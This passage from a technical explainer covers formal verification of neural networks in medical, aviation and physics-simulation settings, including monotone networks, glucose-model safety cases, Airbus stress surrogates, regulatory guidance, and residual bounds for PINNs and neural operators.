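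### Reading a range from two corners

Monotonicity also makes an output range easy to compute. If a network never decreases when any input increases, and its input region is a box, then its exact minimum and maximum are its outputs at the box's lower and upper corners. This is because every point in the box is at least as large as the lower corner in each input, and no larger than the upper corner. The earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never decreases, so running it at x = −1 and x = 2 gives its exact range of 0 to 1, whereas interval arithmetic gave −1 to 2.

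If raising an input lowers the output, the output is highest at that input's lower limit and lowest at its upper limit. In a glucose model that is monotone in every input, the highest prediction comes from the highest past glucose and the least insulin. If another constraint, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change, rules out the combination of inputs that gives the highest or lowest prediction, the bound is still valid but may be too wide.

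Most functions rise in some places and fall in others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference f = P − Q of two subnetworks that never decrease. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b,

P(a) − Q(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ P(b) − Q(a).

Evaluating the subnetworks at two corners is therefore enough to bound the output for any number of inputs. The network's output can still rise or fall as an input increases, so this design does not enforce a rule such as the one for insulin. An engineer could enforce that rule by connecting the insulin inputs only to Q.

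The tightness of the bound depends on how the function is split into a difference P − Q of nondecreasing functions. Take h(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With P = x and Q = 2·max(x − 1, 0), the corner values give bounds of −2 and 2. With P = min(x, 1) and Q = max(x − 1, 0), they give −1 and 1. No split gives a width below 2, because the bound adds the rise of 1 to the fall of 1. For any function, the interval is at least as wide as the total of the rises and falls along any increasing path through the box. A function that oscillates over a wide region therefore gets a loose bound unless the engineer divides the region. For h, dividing at x = 1 gives the exact range.

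Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the interval to the training loss to steer training toward a good split. They compare several methods on an eight-layer network with one input. The table gives each bound's width relative to the range found by sampling.

| Method | Relative width | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 |
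| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 |

Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds as the corner method on this architecture. The bounds are therefore tight because of the network's design and training, and the corner method only makes computing them eleven times as fast. The design works less well in shallow networks. With two layers, the bounds were on average almost six times as wide as the sampled range.

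Constraining the network lowered R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, by at most 0.011. In one case, though, R² fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share rose about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1.05%. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the width penalty. On a model of a tank system, a light penalty narrowed the bounds from 1.88 times the sampled range to almost exactly that range, with hardly any loss of accuracy. A penalty a hundred times as strong cut R² to 0.86.

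### Tracing a limit on the rate of change

A rate-of-change rule limits how far a quantity may move from one time step to the next. If a network predicts several future readings y₁, y₂ and so on, the rule is

|yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ| ≤ Δ for every j.

This needs only one copy of the network, because both readings come from the same run. As with the two copies, the verifier should bound the difference directly, not each reading separately.

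*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) includes this rule in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. The paper's network uses an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data from simulated patients to predict the next six glucose readings, five minutes apart. Its root-mean-square error was 3 mg/dL, well below the allowed 12 mg/dL, but it violated every physiological rule the team first tried to verify, including a limit of 40 mg/dL on how much glucose can change in five minutes. Glucose was in the normal range in 99.75% of the data, so the low average error is weak evidence of how the network behaves outside that range.

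They then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. With past glucose between 109 and 180 mg/dL, they proved that the prediction never changes by more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes. The same proof for a larger network took 16 days. Limits chosen in this way describe what the network can satisfy, and a doctor would still have to judge whether they are right for a patient.

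The original figure of 40 has a weak source. Bagheri and colleagues chose their thresholds from the literature, but for this one they cite *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019), a paper about verification rather than a clinical study. Five months after it appeared, two of its authors used 25 mg/dL in the study with Breton and called this the accepted clinically reasonable change, without citing a source. Yet the real trace in their counterexample drops by 29 mg/dL in five minutes, from 72 to 43. The drop may be a sensor error, but a controller would still receive that reading.

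Kushner and colleagues used the limit to define the allowed inputs, so setting it too low would leave real cases outside the proof. If the limit applies to the outputs instead, setting it too high lets bad predictions pass. A limit of 40, for example, would allow a predicted fall from 180 to 60 mg/dL in 15 minutes. An engineer would need clinical measurements to choose between the two figures.

The safety case also expresses the insulin rule as a fixed limit. One version requires the last prediction to be at most 230 mg/dL when past glucose lies between 211 and 220 and one insulin input is 5. Both networks satisfied it. But the limit doesn't test whether insulin lowers predicted glucose, which requires comparing predictions at two doses. A network could predict 225 with that dose and 215 without it, and still pass.

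### When a plausible rule is false

The insulin rule describes what happens when only the dose changes. In the training data, other things change with the dose, because patients choose their doses in response to their glucose and their plans to eat. If large doses usually come before unlogged meals, a network that violates the rule by predicting a rise in glucose after a large dose may be making the best possible forecast. The violation becomes a dangerous error when a controller uses the network to predict the effect of giving more insulin.

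Holding the other inputs fixed can also make the comparison misleading. Insulin given 25 minutes ago may already have affected the latest glucose readings. If a patient took more insulin but has the same readings, something else, such as food, was probably raising glucose and may continue to do so. A fairer comparison would change the readings after the dose along with the dose itself, but this requires a model of how insulin affects them.

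Some effects also reverse as the input increases. A patient who takes far too much insulin may drink juice to recover and have higher glucose an hour later than after a moderate dose. Reversals can also happen without any human response, as when a wing's lift increases with its angle to the airflow until the wing stalls, and then decreases. If the input region extends past the stall, proving that the predicted lift never falls as the angle increases would show that the network is wrong.

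## From 2022: aviation requirements for remaining life, structural stress and braking distance

Aviation engineers also have to turn expert knowledge into rules that a solver can check, and a regulator has to accept the result. The manufacturer of aircraft software must show that the finished program meets its written requirements and does nothing unintended. For conventional software, part of the evidence is structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure provides almost no information about a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage.

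Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, names three kinds of behavior to check. Generalization is how the network responds to inputs between its training examples. Stability is how it responds to small disturbances around those examples, and robustness is how it responds near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. These definitions include no numerical limits, so someone still has to choose them.

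### The remaining life of a bearing

An airline can save money by replacing a part when it is nearly worn out instead of on a fixed date, but it needs an estimate of how long the part will last. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a network that estimates this remaining useful life for mechanical parts such as bearings. Its inputs are condition indicators (measures of wear, such as vibration strength) recorded over a window of time. The estimates are meant for planning maintenance on the ground, though a similar network could inform pilots about component health in flight.

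Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used this estimator in a joint project called ForMuLA, short for Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance. They wanted to know whether mathematical proofs could serve as evidence for certification, and they published their report in April 2023. Collins had already entered the network in the annual verification competition, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three kinds of property for it:

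- *Stability*: if the readings x′ are close to a recorded case x, the estimate f(x′) must be close to f(x).
- *Monotonicity*: if the readings shift steadily away from a recorded case, the estimate must move in the expected direction. The competition problems use shifts of between 5% and 20%.
- *If-then*: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range too.

Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 400 hours left. With a tolerance of 20 hours, stability requires every estimate for nearly identical readings to lie between 380 and 420 hours. Monotonicity requires the estimate to be at most 400 hours when the wear indicators are up to 10% higher. Like the wildfire detector's rule, this requirement compares each new estimate only with the original one.

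If-then properties can exclude a network that predicts the same remaining life for every bearing, because they can require non-overlapping predictions for new and worn bearings. For example, one rule might require more than 800 hours when every indicator is in the range for a new bearing, and another might require less than 100 hours when every indicator is in the range for a badly worn one.

Kirov and Rollini (2024) formulated these requirements mathematically in *Benchmark*, and they thank Eric DeWind and David Larsen for feedback on the properties and for data on worn bearings. Unlike a generator's rating, the limits do not come from a data sheet. The designers varied the width of the if-then ranges to give a competition problems of different complexity, so a proof over one of those ranges does not necessarily answer a maintenance engineer's question.

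The requirements apply to every possible input, but proving them over the whole input space would be very hard for a network with hundreds of inputs. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced each global requirement with a set of local ones, centered on the points of the test dataset. They combined bound propagation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for a counterexample. They did not establish how well the local properties approximate the global requirement, but planned to derive bounds on the difference in later work. Until such bounds exist, the proofs cover only inputs near the recorded bearing data, which may not include the way another bearing wears.

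EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behavior for several of EASA's main certification objectives. But the tools still need to handle larger models and more inputs, and the report does not recommend any particular one. Collins also had an interest in a positive result, since one of the project's goals, according to Cofer's slides, was to position the company as a technology leader in the area.

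### Counterexamples that could never happen

To verify an if-then property, an engineer usually defines the input region by taking the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu of Collins objects that this treats the inputs as independent, although measurements of the physical environment are often strongly correlated. This matters throughout aviation because the region can then include conditions that do not occur in real operation, and a counterexample from those conditions is no use for certification.

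Air temperature and altitude are a simple example. The temperature is typically about 15 °C at sea level and −56 °C at 11 km. If the weather can shift both figures by 20 °C in either direction, the input box has to include temperatures from −76 to 35 °C at every altitude. A solver might then reject a network because of its output at 11 km and 35 °C, a combination no aircraft will encounter.

Liu's remedy is to use the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of recorded inputs:

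x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₘxₘ, where every λₖ ≥ 0 and the λₖ add up to 1.

In the example, the hull allows a range of only 40 degrees at each altitude and covers 36% of the box's area. Its constraints are linear, so leading verification tools can use it directly.

The hull has drawbacks too. If two inputs have a curved relationship, averaging recorded points can produce combinations that never occur. The hull also ends where the data end, so a proof does not cover a flight on a colder day than any recorded. With many inputs, new cases often fall outside the hull of the old ones, and engineers would then have to choose between a region with impossible inputs and one that omits possible inputs.

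### A two-zone tolerance for stress

The Airbus surrogate that predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads has a more detailed stability requirement. Its tolerance depends on the size of the predicted stress. Ducoffe and colleagues set the numbers to reflect safety requirements from the aircraft structure experts who were helping to develop the maintenance system. Starting from a test point x, each load may change by up to 5% of its own value:

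|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 0.05·|xⱼ| for every load j.

Every predicted stress must then satisfy

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

The model works with normalized values, so these numbers have no physical unit. A predicted stress of 4 must stay between 3 and 5, a change of up to 25%, and a predicted stress of 60 must stay between 57 and 63. Plotting the allowed change against the predicted stress gives a band that is flat in the middle and widens on both sides. Ducoffe and colleagues call this shape a bow tie, with a knot for small stresses and wings for large ones.

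A fixed tolerance makes sense for small stresses. Under a 5% tolerance, a stress of 0.1 could change by only 0.005, and an engineer would learn very little from a failure at that level. But the tolerance drops from 1 at a stress of exactly 10 to about 0.5 just above it, and does not reach 1 again until the stress is 20.

Similarly, the rule for the loads allows a load of 200 to change by 10 but does not allow a load of zero to change at all, even though a sensor or a load calculation can also be wrong near zero.

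### Checking 1,000 points in 17 seconds

Ducoffe and colleagues tested the requirement at 1,000 points chosen to represent the operating domain, using networks with two hidden layers of 165 neurons. They ran three methods in sequence, so the slowest was needed only for points the others could not settle.

The first method is an attack called projected gradient descent. It uses the network's gradient to find which changes in the loads would move a chosen stress the most, takes a small step in that direction, and brings any load that exceeds its 5% limit back within it. The attack tried to push each of the 81 stresses both up and down, repeating these steps 20 times for each target. A single success was enough to refute the whole input point.

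CROWN then computed bounds at the remaining points, and a MILP solver settled those where the bounds were too loose. Each solver run covered all 162 upper and lower limits at once. Ducoffe and colleagues gave each limit a 0-or-1 variable that can equal 1 only if the output breaks that limit, and required the variables to add up to at least 1. If the solver finds a solution, at least one stress is out of tolerance, and if it shows that none exists, all 81 stresses are stable.

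The table compares a model trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) with one trained for 500.

| Step | 2 epochs: points settled | Seconds | 500 epochs: points settled | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 refuted | 10.7 | 448 refuted | 11.5 |
| CROWN | 554 proven | 2.0 | 529 proven | 1.9 |
| MILP | 4 proven | 3.9 | 23 proven | 307 |
| All three | 1,000 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 320 |
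| MILP alone | 1,000 | 267 | 1,000 | 1,091 |

The sequence was 16 times as fast as the MILP solver alone for the first model and 3.4 times as fast for the second. Longer training made CROWN less effective, and the 23 points CROWN left undecided took 96% of the total time. Leaving CROWN out raised the total for the 500-epoch model from 320 to 580 seconds. Omitting it made little difference for the 2-epoch model, because the MILP program runs its own quick bound propagation before it calls the solver.

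The attack found a counterexample at every point that had one, so the MILP solver never had to search for a violation the attack missed. This may change because Airbus is training its models to be more stable, which Ducoffe and colleagues expect will make counterexamples harder to find and proofs take longer.

### Is the model or the requirement at fault?

A point fails if any one of its 81 stresses is unstable, so the failure of about 44% of the points is a weaker reason to reject the model than it appears. If the stresses failed independently and equally often, each would have to fail at only 0.7% of the points to produce this result. The failures are actually uneven. In the slides *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe reports that most outputs are naturally stable and about 40% are problematic.

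The requirement may also be too strict for an accurate model. Suppose a stress is the sum of contributions from separate loads, as it is in a structure that deforms only slightly. One load contributes 50 and another −20, so the stress is 30 and is allowed to change by at most 1.5. If the first load grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the stress becomes 52.5 − 19 = 33.5, a change of 3.5. A perfect surrogate would therefore fail the requirement.

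Such a stress can change by 5% of the sum of the *sizes* of its contributions, while the requirement for large stresses allows only 5% of the size of their sum. The two are equal only if every load pushes the stress in the same direction, which is unlikely with 216 loads. The problem arises partly because each load is allowed to vary independently. If all the loads rose together by 5%, the stress would rise by 5% and meet the requirement. Liu's point about correlated inputs therefore applies here too, because the loads on a wing in a gust do not vary independently.

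The failures fit this explanation. Ducoffe and colleagues found counterexamples mainly for stresses above 10, where the tolerance is relative, and almost none below. They concluded that researchers should investigate looser limits. They also want to improve the model because its stability varies greatly from one stress to another.

An engineer could separate the two causes by running the original physics simulation on the loads of each counterexample. If the simulated stress changes as much as the predicted stress, the requirement is wrong, but if the simulated stress hardly changes, the surrogate is wrong. The simulation is slow, but checking every counterexample would take 442 extra runs, far fewer than exploring the region around every point.

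The distinction also matters for retraining. Ducoffe's slides describe adding perturbed loads to the training data. The target can be either the true stress for the original loads or the network's own prediction, clipped to the tolerance. The first teaches the network to ignore the change in load, which would make it less accurate wherever the real stress changes with the load. The second penalizes only changes beyond the limit. The slides also describe certified training, which penalizes the bounds that a verifier computes instead of individual attacks. For five of the problematic stresses, each with its own network, this reduced the attack's success rate by 5–10% compared with the earlier models. If the requirement is too strict, all these methods would train the network to meet a limit that changes in the aircraft's real stresses exceed.

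### Braking distance: one run or two

A surrogate for braking distance can help warn pilots that an aircraft may run off the end of a runway. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, uses one to teach formal methods. Its example network takes six inputs: the aircraft's weight and speed, the air temperature, the altitude, the wind and the slope of the runway. If d is the estimated distance and L is the length of the runway, the network's two outputs are

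landing score = L − d and go-around score = d − L.

The higher score determines whether the pilot should land or go around (break off the landing and climb away). This turns a continuous estimate into a choice between two labels, but the threshold is a physical quantity, the length of the runway.

A safety property concerns individual runs of the network. In Urban's example, the runway length is 2,500 (presumably meters), each input is scaled between −1 and 1, and the network must always recommend landing, so the braking distance d must stay below 2,500 for every allowed input. Interval arithmetic puts the difference between the two scores in the range −6,171 to 5,000, which corresponds to a braking distance between 0 and about 5,586. The analysis raises an alarm because this range extends above 2,500.

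Following the weights more carefully shows that the alarm is false. One neuron in the last hidden layer accounts for 3,184 of the upper limit of 5,586, but it could contribute that much only if one of the three neurons in the previous layer were at its maximum and the other two were at zero. Those three depend on the same earlier neurons and tend to rise together, so the last-layer neuron can contribute only about 190. The network's estimate reaches 1,864 at one corner of the input box and never exceeds about 2,060, well short of the end of the runway.

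A hypersafety property, also called a relational property, compares two or more runs. The obvious example for braking is monotonicity in speed. At constant deceleration, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so landing 10% faster takes 21% more runway. An expert would expect a similar rule for weight, but not necessarily for every input. Ducoffe's slides therefore list partial monotonicity, which covers only some inputs, as a requirement for surrogate models.

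Urban's small network passes the safety check but breaks this rule. With the other five inputs at 0, raising the scaled speed from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers the estimated distance from 94.5 to 87.7. This does no harm on a runway of 2,500, since the recommendation is to land in both cases. If a real surrogate's estimate dipped like this near the runway's length, the recommendation could be for one aircraft to go around and a slightly faster one to land.

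Neither check shows that the estimate is accurate.

### Bounding the error everywhere

Collins has a method that does bound the error for models with few inputs. Clavière (2025) describes it in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where a proof fails, it collects or generates more data and divides the region further. Collins used it to verify a neural network for an avionics function. The bound needs no confidence level, unlike the statistical bounds that engineers more often use.

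Bounding the error also requires some knowledge of the true function between data points, which monotonicity can provide. Suppose a slow but trusted calculation gives a braking distance of 1,000 m at one speed and 1,040 m at a slightly higher one. If the distance never decreases with speed, it must lie between these two values for every speed in between. If a verifier proves that the network's output over the same speeds lies between 990 and 1,050 m, the error is at most 50 m, because 1,050 − 1,000 and 1,040 − 990 both equal 50.

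That is not enough if the engineer wants to prove an error of at most 40 m. One more run of the trusted calculation, halfway between the two speeds, might give 1,019 m. The verifier might then bound the network's output between 995 and 1,025 m in the lower half of the speed range and between 1,012 and 1,048 m in the upper half. The error would be at most 25 m in the lower half and 29 m in the upper half, so the requirement would hold throughout.

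Zakrzewski's 2001 look-up-table method uses a similar idea, but with a uniform grid. Clavière's method uses small regions only where the proof requires them, and is designed to generate as little new data as possible. It is still limited to low-dimensional inputs with well-defined bounds. Halving the range of each of the Airbus surrogate's 216 loads just once would produce about 10⁶⁵ regions.

Cofer made a similar distinction in 2023, arguing that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could eventually support even the most critical functions, because engineers may be able to show that these networks do nothing unintended. This could require formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer counts fuel measurement among the applications with a simple operating domain, but not camera-based landing systems.

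### What regulators ask for

EASA's main guidance is the *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work with one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the guidance sets objectives and describes the evidence EASA expects. Objective LM-04 requires quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalizes, and other objectives concern its performance on independent data. Applicants must also show that small disturbances and unusual conditions do not cause failures.

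Formal methods are one possible way to meet these objectives, but EASA was still exploring whether to accept them when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote their comparison. EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete ways of complying, and has published the project's final report. An applicant could therefore offer an error bound like Clavière's for LM-04, or combine extensive testing with a theoretical analysis.

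Aviation rates software by how serious a failure would be, from level A for the most critical functions to level D for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A or B. It also limits applications to networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service, so it would not yet consider a controller that learned by trial and error.

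The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual projects instead of general guidance. Its first test case was another Collins network, which recommends an economical cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it for its low risk, as it is a level D function and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins first submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded it in an approved document called an issue paper.

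A common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is supposed to bring the two approaches together. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still described the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of June 2027 for a separate document of supporting information.

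The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. This excludes the functions where a proof would be most valuable. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to "play a large role" in putting machine learning on aircraft, but Kirov works for Collins, which has invested in these methods.

The FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including expected error and sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input does. A proof like the Airbus one bounds sensitivity around a test point. Expected error is a statistical quantity, and a worst-case proof can only place an upper limit on it.

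## From 2023: surrogates for differential equations

Clavière's method can bound a surrogate's error only with some knowledge of the correct answer between data points. Many engineering surrogates replace a simulation that solves a differential equation. The equation can provide this knowledge, because an engineer can check whether an output satisfies it without knowing the solution.

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rates of change. Take a metal rod one meter long that an electric current heats evenly, with both ends held at 0 °C. If u(x) is the steady temperature x meters from one end, then

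−u″(x) = 80, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Here u″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope of u changes, and 80 is the heating divided by the rod's thermal conductivity. The solution is u(x) = 40x(1 − x), which peaks at 10 °C in the middle. Most equations in engineering involve several variables and have no such formula for their solutions, so conventional solvers approximate them on a grid.

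### Two kinds of network, one kind of specification

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position, a time or both and returns the value of the solution there. Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) describe the usual training in *Learn and Verify*. The program picks random points, computes the network's derivatives there, and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. It also penalizes wrong starting values. This needs no solved examples, but the network normally solves only one problem, so a different heating pattern, for example, requires training again.

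A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the heating at every point of the rod, and returns the whole solution. Once trained, it can compute the solution for a new heating pattern in a single pass. The DeepONets that Faza and colleagues study are one type, and the Fourier neural operator (FNO) is another. An FNO splits a function into waves of different frequencies, multiplies each wave by learned weights and adds the waves back together.

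For both kinds, the equation supplies a specification. If a network outputs v(x) for the rod, its residual is

r(x) = −v″(x) − 80,

and the specification requires |r(x)| ≤ ε at every point and |v| ≤ δ at both ends. Zakrzewski needed a trusted table of correct fuel masses, but here nobody has to compute a single correct temperature. The engineer only chooses ε and δ. As with the table, a mistake in the equation becomes part of the specification. A network that always outputs zero, which would pass any stability test, has a residual of −80 and fails.

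A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Its residual on the rod would be −80 almost everywhere, however accurate its temperatures were. Networks for such equations therefore use smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

### Bounding the residual everywhere

In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) call a PINN correct if its errors in the starting values, the boundary values and the equation itself each stay below a tolerance over the whole continuous region. Ordinary bound propagation can check the starting values. Checking the error in the equation, called the residual, also requires bounds on derivatives, which their method, ∂-CROWN, provides.

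For a network with one input and one hidden layer, v(x) = Σₖ wₖ·tanh(Wₖx + bₖ), the second derivative is

v″(x) = Σₖ wₖ·Wₖ²·tanh″(Wₖx + bₖ).

tanh″ always lies between −0.77 and 0.77, which gives a crude bound, but its range over a short stretch of the rod is much smaller. ∂-CROWN bounds the derivatives of tanh above and below by straight lines, as CROWN does for tanh itself, and carries these linear bounds through the chain rule layer by layer. Where the equation multiplies two quantities, such as a speed and its slope, it uses the linear bounds on products described earlier. It then repeatedly splits the region where the proven bound is furthest from the largest value found by sampling.

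Eiras and colleagues applied the method to four PINNs, each with position and time as inputs, and ran the proofs on a laptop. The table gives the largest squared residual.

| Equation | 10,000 samples | 1 million samples | Proven bound | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 |
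| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater pollution) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 |

The diffusion–sorption network appeared very accurate when its residual was sampled at 10,000 points, but a sample of a million points had a maximum squared residual almost 20,000 times as large. The proven upper bound is not much higher. Computing it took 28 days, whereas Eiras and colleagues give the conventional solver's time for this equation as about a minute. That much computation is hard to justify for a PINN that solves only one problem.

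They also stress that their bounds do not guarantee an accurate solution. The Allen–Cahn network's squared residual exceeds 10 at some point, yet its average measured error is only about 0.008.

### When a small residual means a small error

For the rod, the link between the residual and the error takes only a few steps. Let e = v − u be the network's error. Subtracting the two equations gives −e″ = r. Now consider

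g(x) = δ + ε·x(1 − x)/2 − e(x).

Its second derivative is r − ε, which is never positive, so the graph of g never curves upward and lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints. Both endpoints are at least zero because |e| ≤ δ there. Therefore g is never negative, and e is at most δ + ε·x(1 − x)/2. The same argument applied to −e gives the lower limit. Since x(1 − x)/2 is at most 1/8,

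|v(x) − u(x)| ≤ δ + ε/8 at every point.

For a rod of length L, the factor 1/8 becomes L²/8. Two imaginary networks show how informative this bound can be:

- The output 40.4x(1 − x) has a residual of 0.8 everywhere. The bound is 0.1 °C, which is exactly the largest error.
- The output 40x(1 − x) + 0.1·sin(10πx) also has a largest error of 0.1 °C. But its ripple bends sharply, so the residual reaches 98.7 and the bound is 12.3 °C, more than the rod's peak temperature.

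A small residual therefore proves that the error is small, but a large residual doesn't prove that the error is large.

In problems that change with time, the error can also grow or shrink by itself. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, give a bound for linear equations. If the starting error is at most ζ₀ and the residual at time s is at most ζ(s), the error at time t is at most

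M·e^(ωt)·ζ₀ + ∫₀ᵗ M·e^(ω(t−s))·ζ(s) ds.

The constants M and ω describe how fast the physical system amplifies a disturbance. Suppose M is 1, the starting error is 0.1 and the residual never exceeds 0.01. With ω = −1, as in a system that settles down, the error after ten time units is at most about 0.01. With ω = 0 it is at most 0.2, and with ω = 1 the bound is about 2,400. Whether a given residual guarantees a small error therefore depends on the system. The formula requires a well-posed equation, known values of M and ω, and boundary values that the network meets exactly, although in some systems an extra term covers boundary errors.

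The formula also needs a proven limit on the residual. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, point out that Hillebrecht and Unger evaluated the residual only at separate points and so could miss a narrow spike. Error formulas of this kind often use the residual's integrated size instead of its maximum. Gründler and colleagues bound such integrals by enclosing the network and its derivatives on small boxes, adding up the results and subdividing the boxes that contribute most of the uncertainty. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, do something similar for the heat and wave equations. They argue that such bounds have to be computed after training, because a theorem that an accurate network exists does not guarantee that training will find it. *Pointwise Error Estimates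 for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the residual at sampled points and adds a separate, certified term to account for the region between them.

Tanaka and Yatabe avoid growth constants by training two extra networks to enclose the solution. For the cooling equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, the function 1 − t + t²/2 starts at 1 and its slope is never below what the equation requires, so it can't fall below the solution. Subtracting t³/6 makes the slope too low, which gives a lower bound. At t = 1, the two functions put the solution between 0.333 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.368. They check the slope conditions with interval arithmetic that includes rounding errors, so the enclosure is proven. So far they have applied the method only to ordinary differential equations, which have a single input such as time.

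### Positivity and conservation

An engineer may instead want to prove that a surrogate obeys a simpler physical rule, such as that a concentration is never negative. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, 2026) checked two such rules for FNOs that predict how a substance drifts, spreads and decays along a line with its ends joined. Positivity requires every output to be at least zero when every input concentration is at least 0.1. Conservation requires that the average concentration not increase by more than 0.05, since the substance can decay but none is added.

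Their key step was to fix the grid. Splitting the grid values into waves, scaling the waves and recombining them is then a linear operation, so one matrix can represent it exactly. With ReLU activations, the whole FNO becomes an ordinary piecewise linear network, which they passed to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. The inputs could range from 0 to 5, with a limit on the difference between neighboring grid points.

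| Rule and models | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity, 6 models without ReLUs | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Positivity, 4 models with ReLUs | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conservation, all 10 models | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The models had only 85 to 117 parameters and grids of 8 to 32 points. Both proofs concern models without ReLU, which are linear apart from constant terms, so solving a linear program for each grid point could have proved the same properties. A simple gradient search found negative outputs for the three models on which Z3 timed out. The many violations are weak evidence about well-trained FNOs, because Baheri and Laguna Peralta left the hidden layers at random values and fitted only the last layer, to 500 examples.

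The matrix is the main obstacle to larger models. Its size grows with the square of the product of the number of grid points and the number of values stored at each. A practical FNO with 128 grid points and 32 values per point would need a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns in each layer, and Z3 would also have to cover the on and off cases of thousands of ReLUs. Baheri and Laguna Peralta tried replacing the wave calculation with a constant, which let them handle models with up to 3,249 parameters. They acknowledge that the proofs apply only to the simplified model. One of the simplified model's four conservation counterexamples did not violate the rule in the original FNO.

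These rules would be weak specifications even for a large model. An FNO that always outputs zero satisfies both. Its output also satisfies the differential equation exactly, because the equation has no source term, but it does not depend on the starting concentration.

### Why a proof on one grid may fail on another

A neural operator is supposed to work on functions, and users may run the same weights on a finer grid than the one used in training. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give an example of how a proof on one grid can then mislead. Take eight evenly spaced grid points from 0 to 7/8 and two inputs:

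a(x) = sin(2πx) and b(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1·(1 − cos(16πx)).

The extra term is zero at all eight grid points and rises to 0.2 halfway between them. The operator in the example keeps the average of its input, halves the slowest wave and removes everything else. Since the extra term has an average of 0.1, the two outputs differ by 0.1 everywhere. A verifier on the eight-point grid receives identical inputs and reports no difference, though it would detect one on a sixteen-point grid.

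Hsiang and colleagues therefore verify the operator on continuous functions. Each FNO layer computes an integral over the whole region, which a computer normally approximates with a sum over grid points. Hsiang and colleagues bound the approximation error and add it to the bounds they propagate, together with limits on the slope between points. A finer grid tightens the bounds without changing the operator they apply to. The user has to limit how steep the input can be, since otherwise it could spike between any two grid points without being detected.

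They also bounded residuals and converted them into solution errors. The table gives maximum values for the first three equations and, for Burgers' equation, a measure integrated over position and time.

| Equation | Proven residual | Proven error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 |
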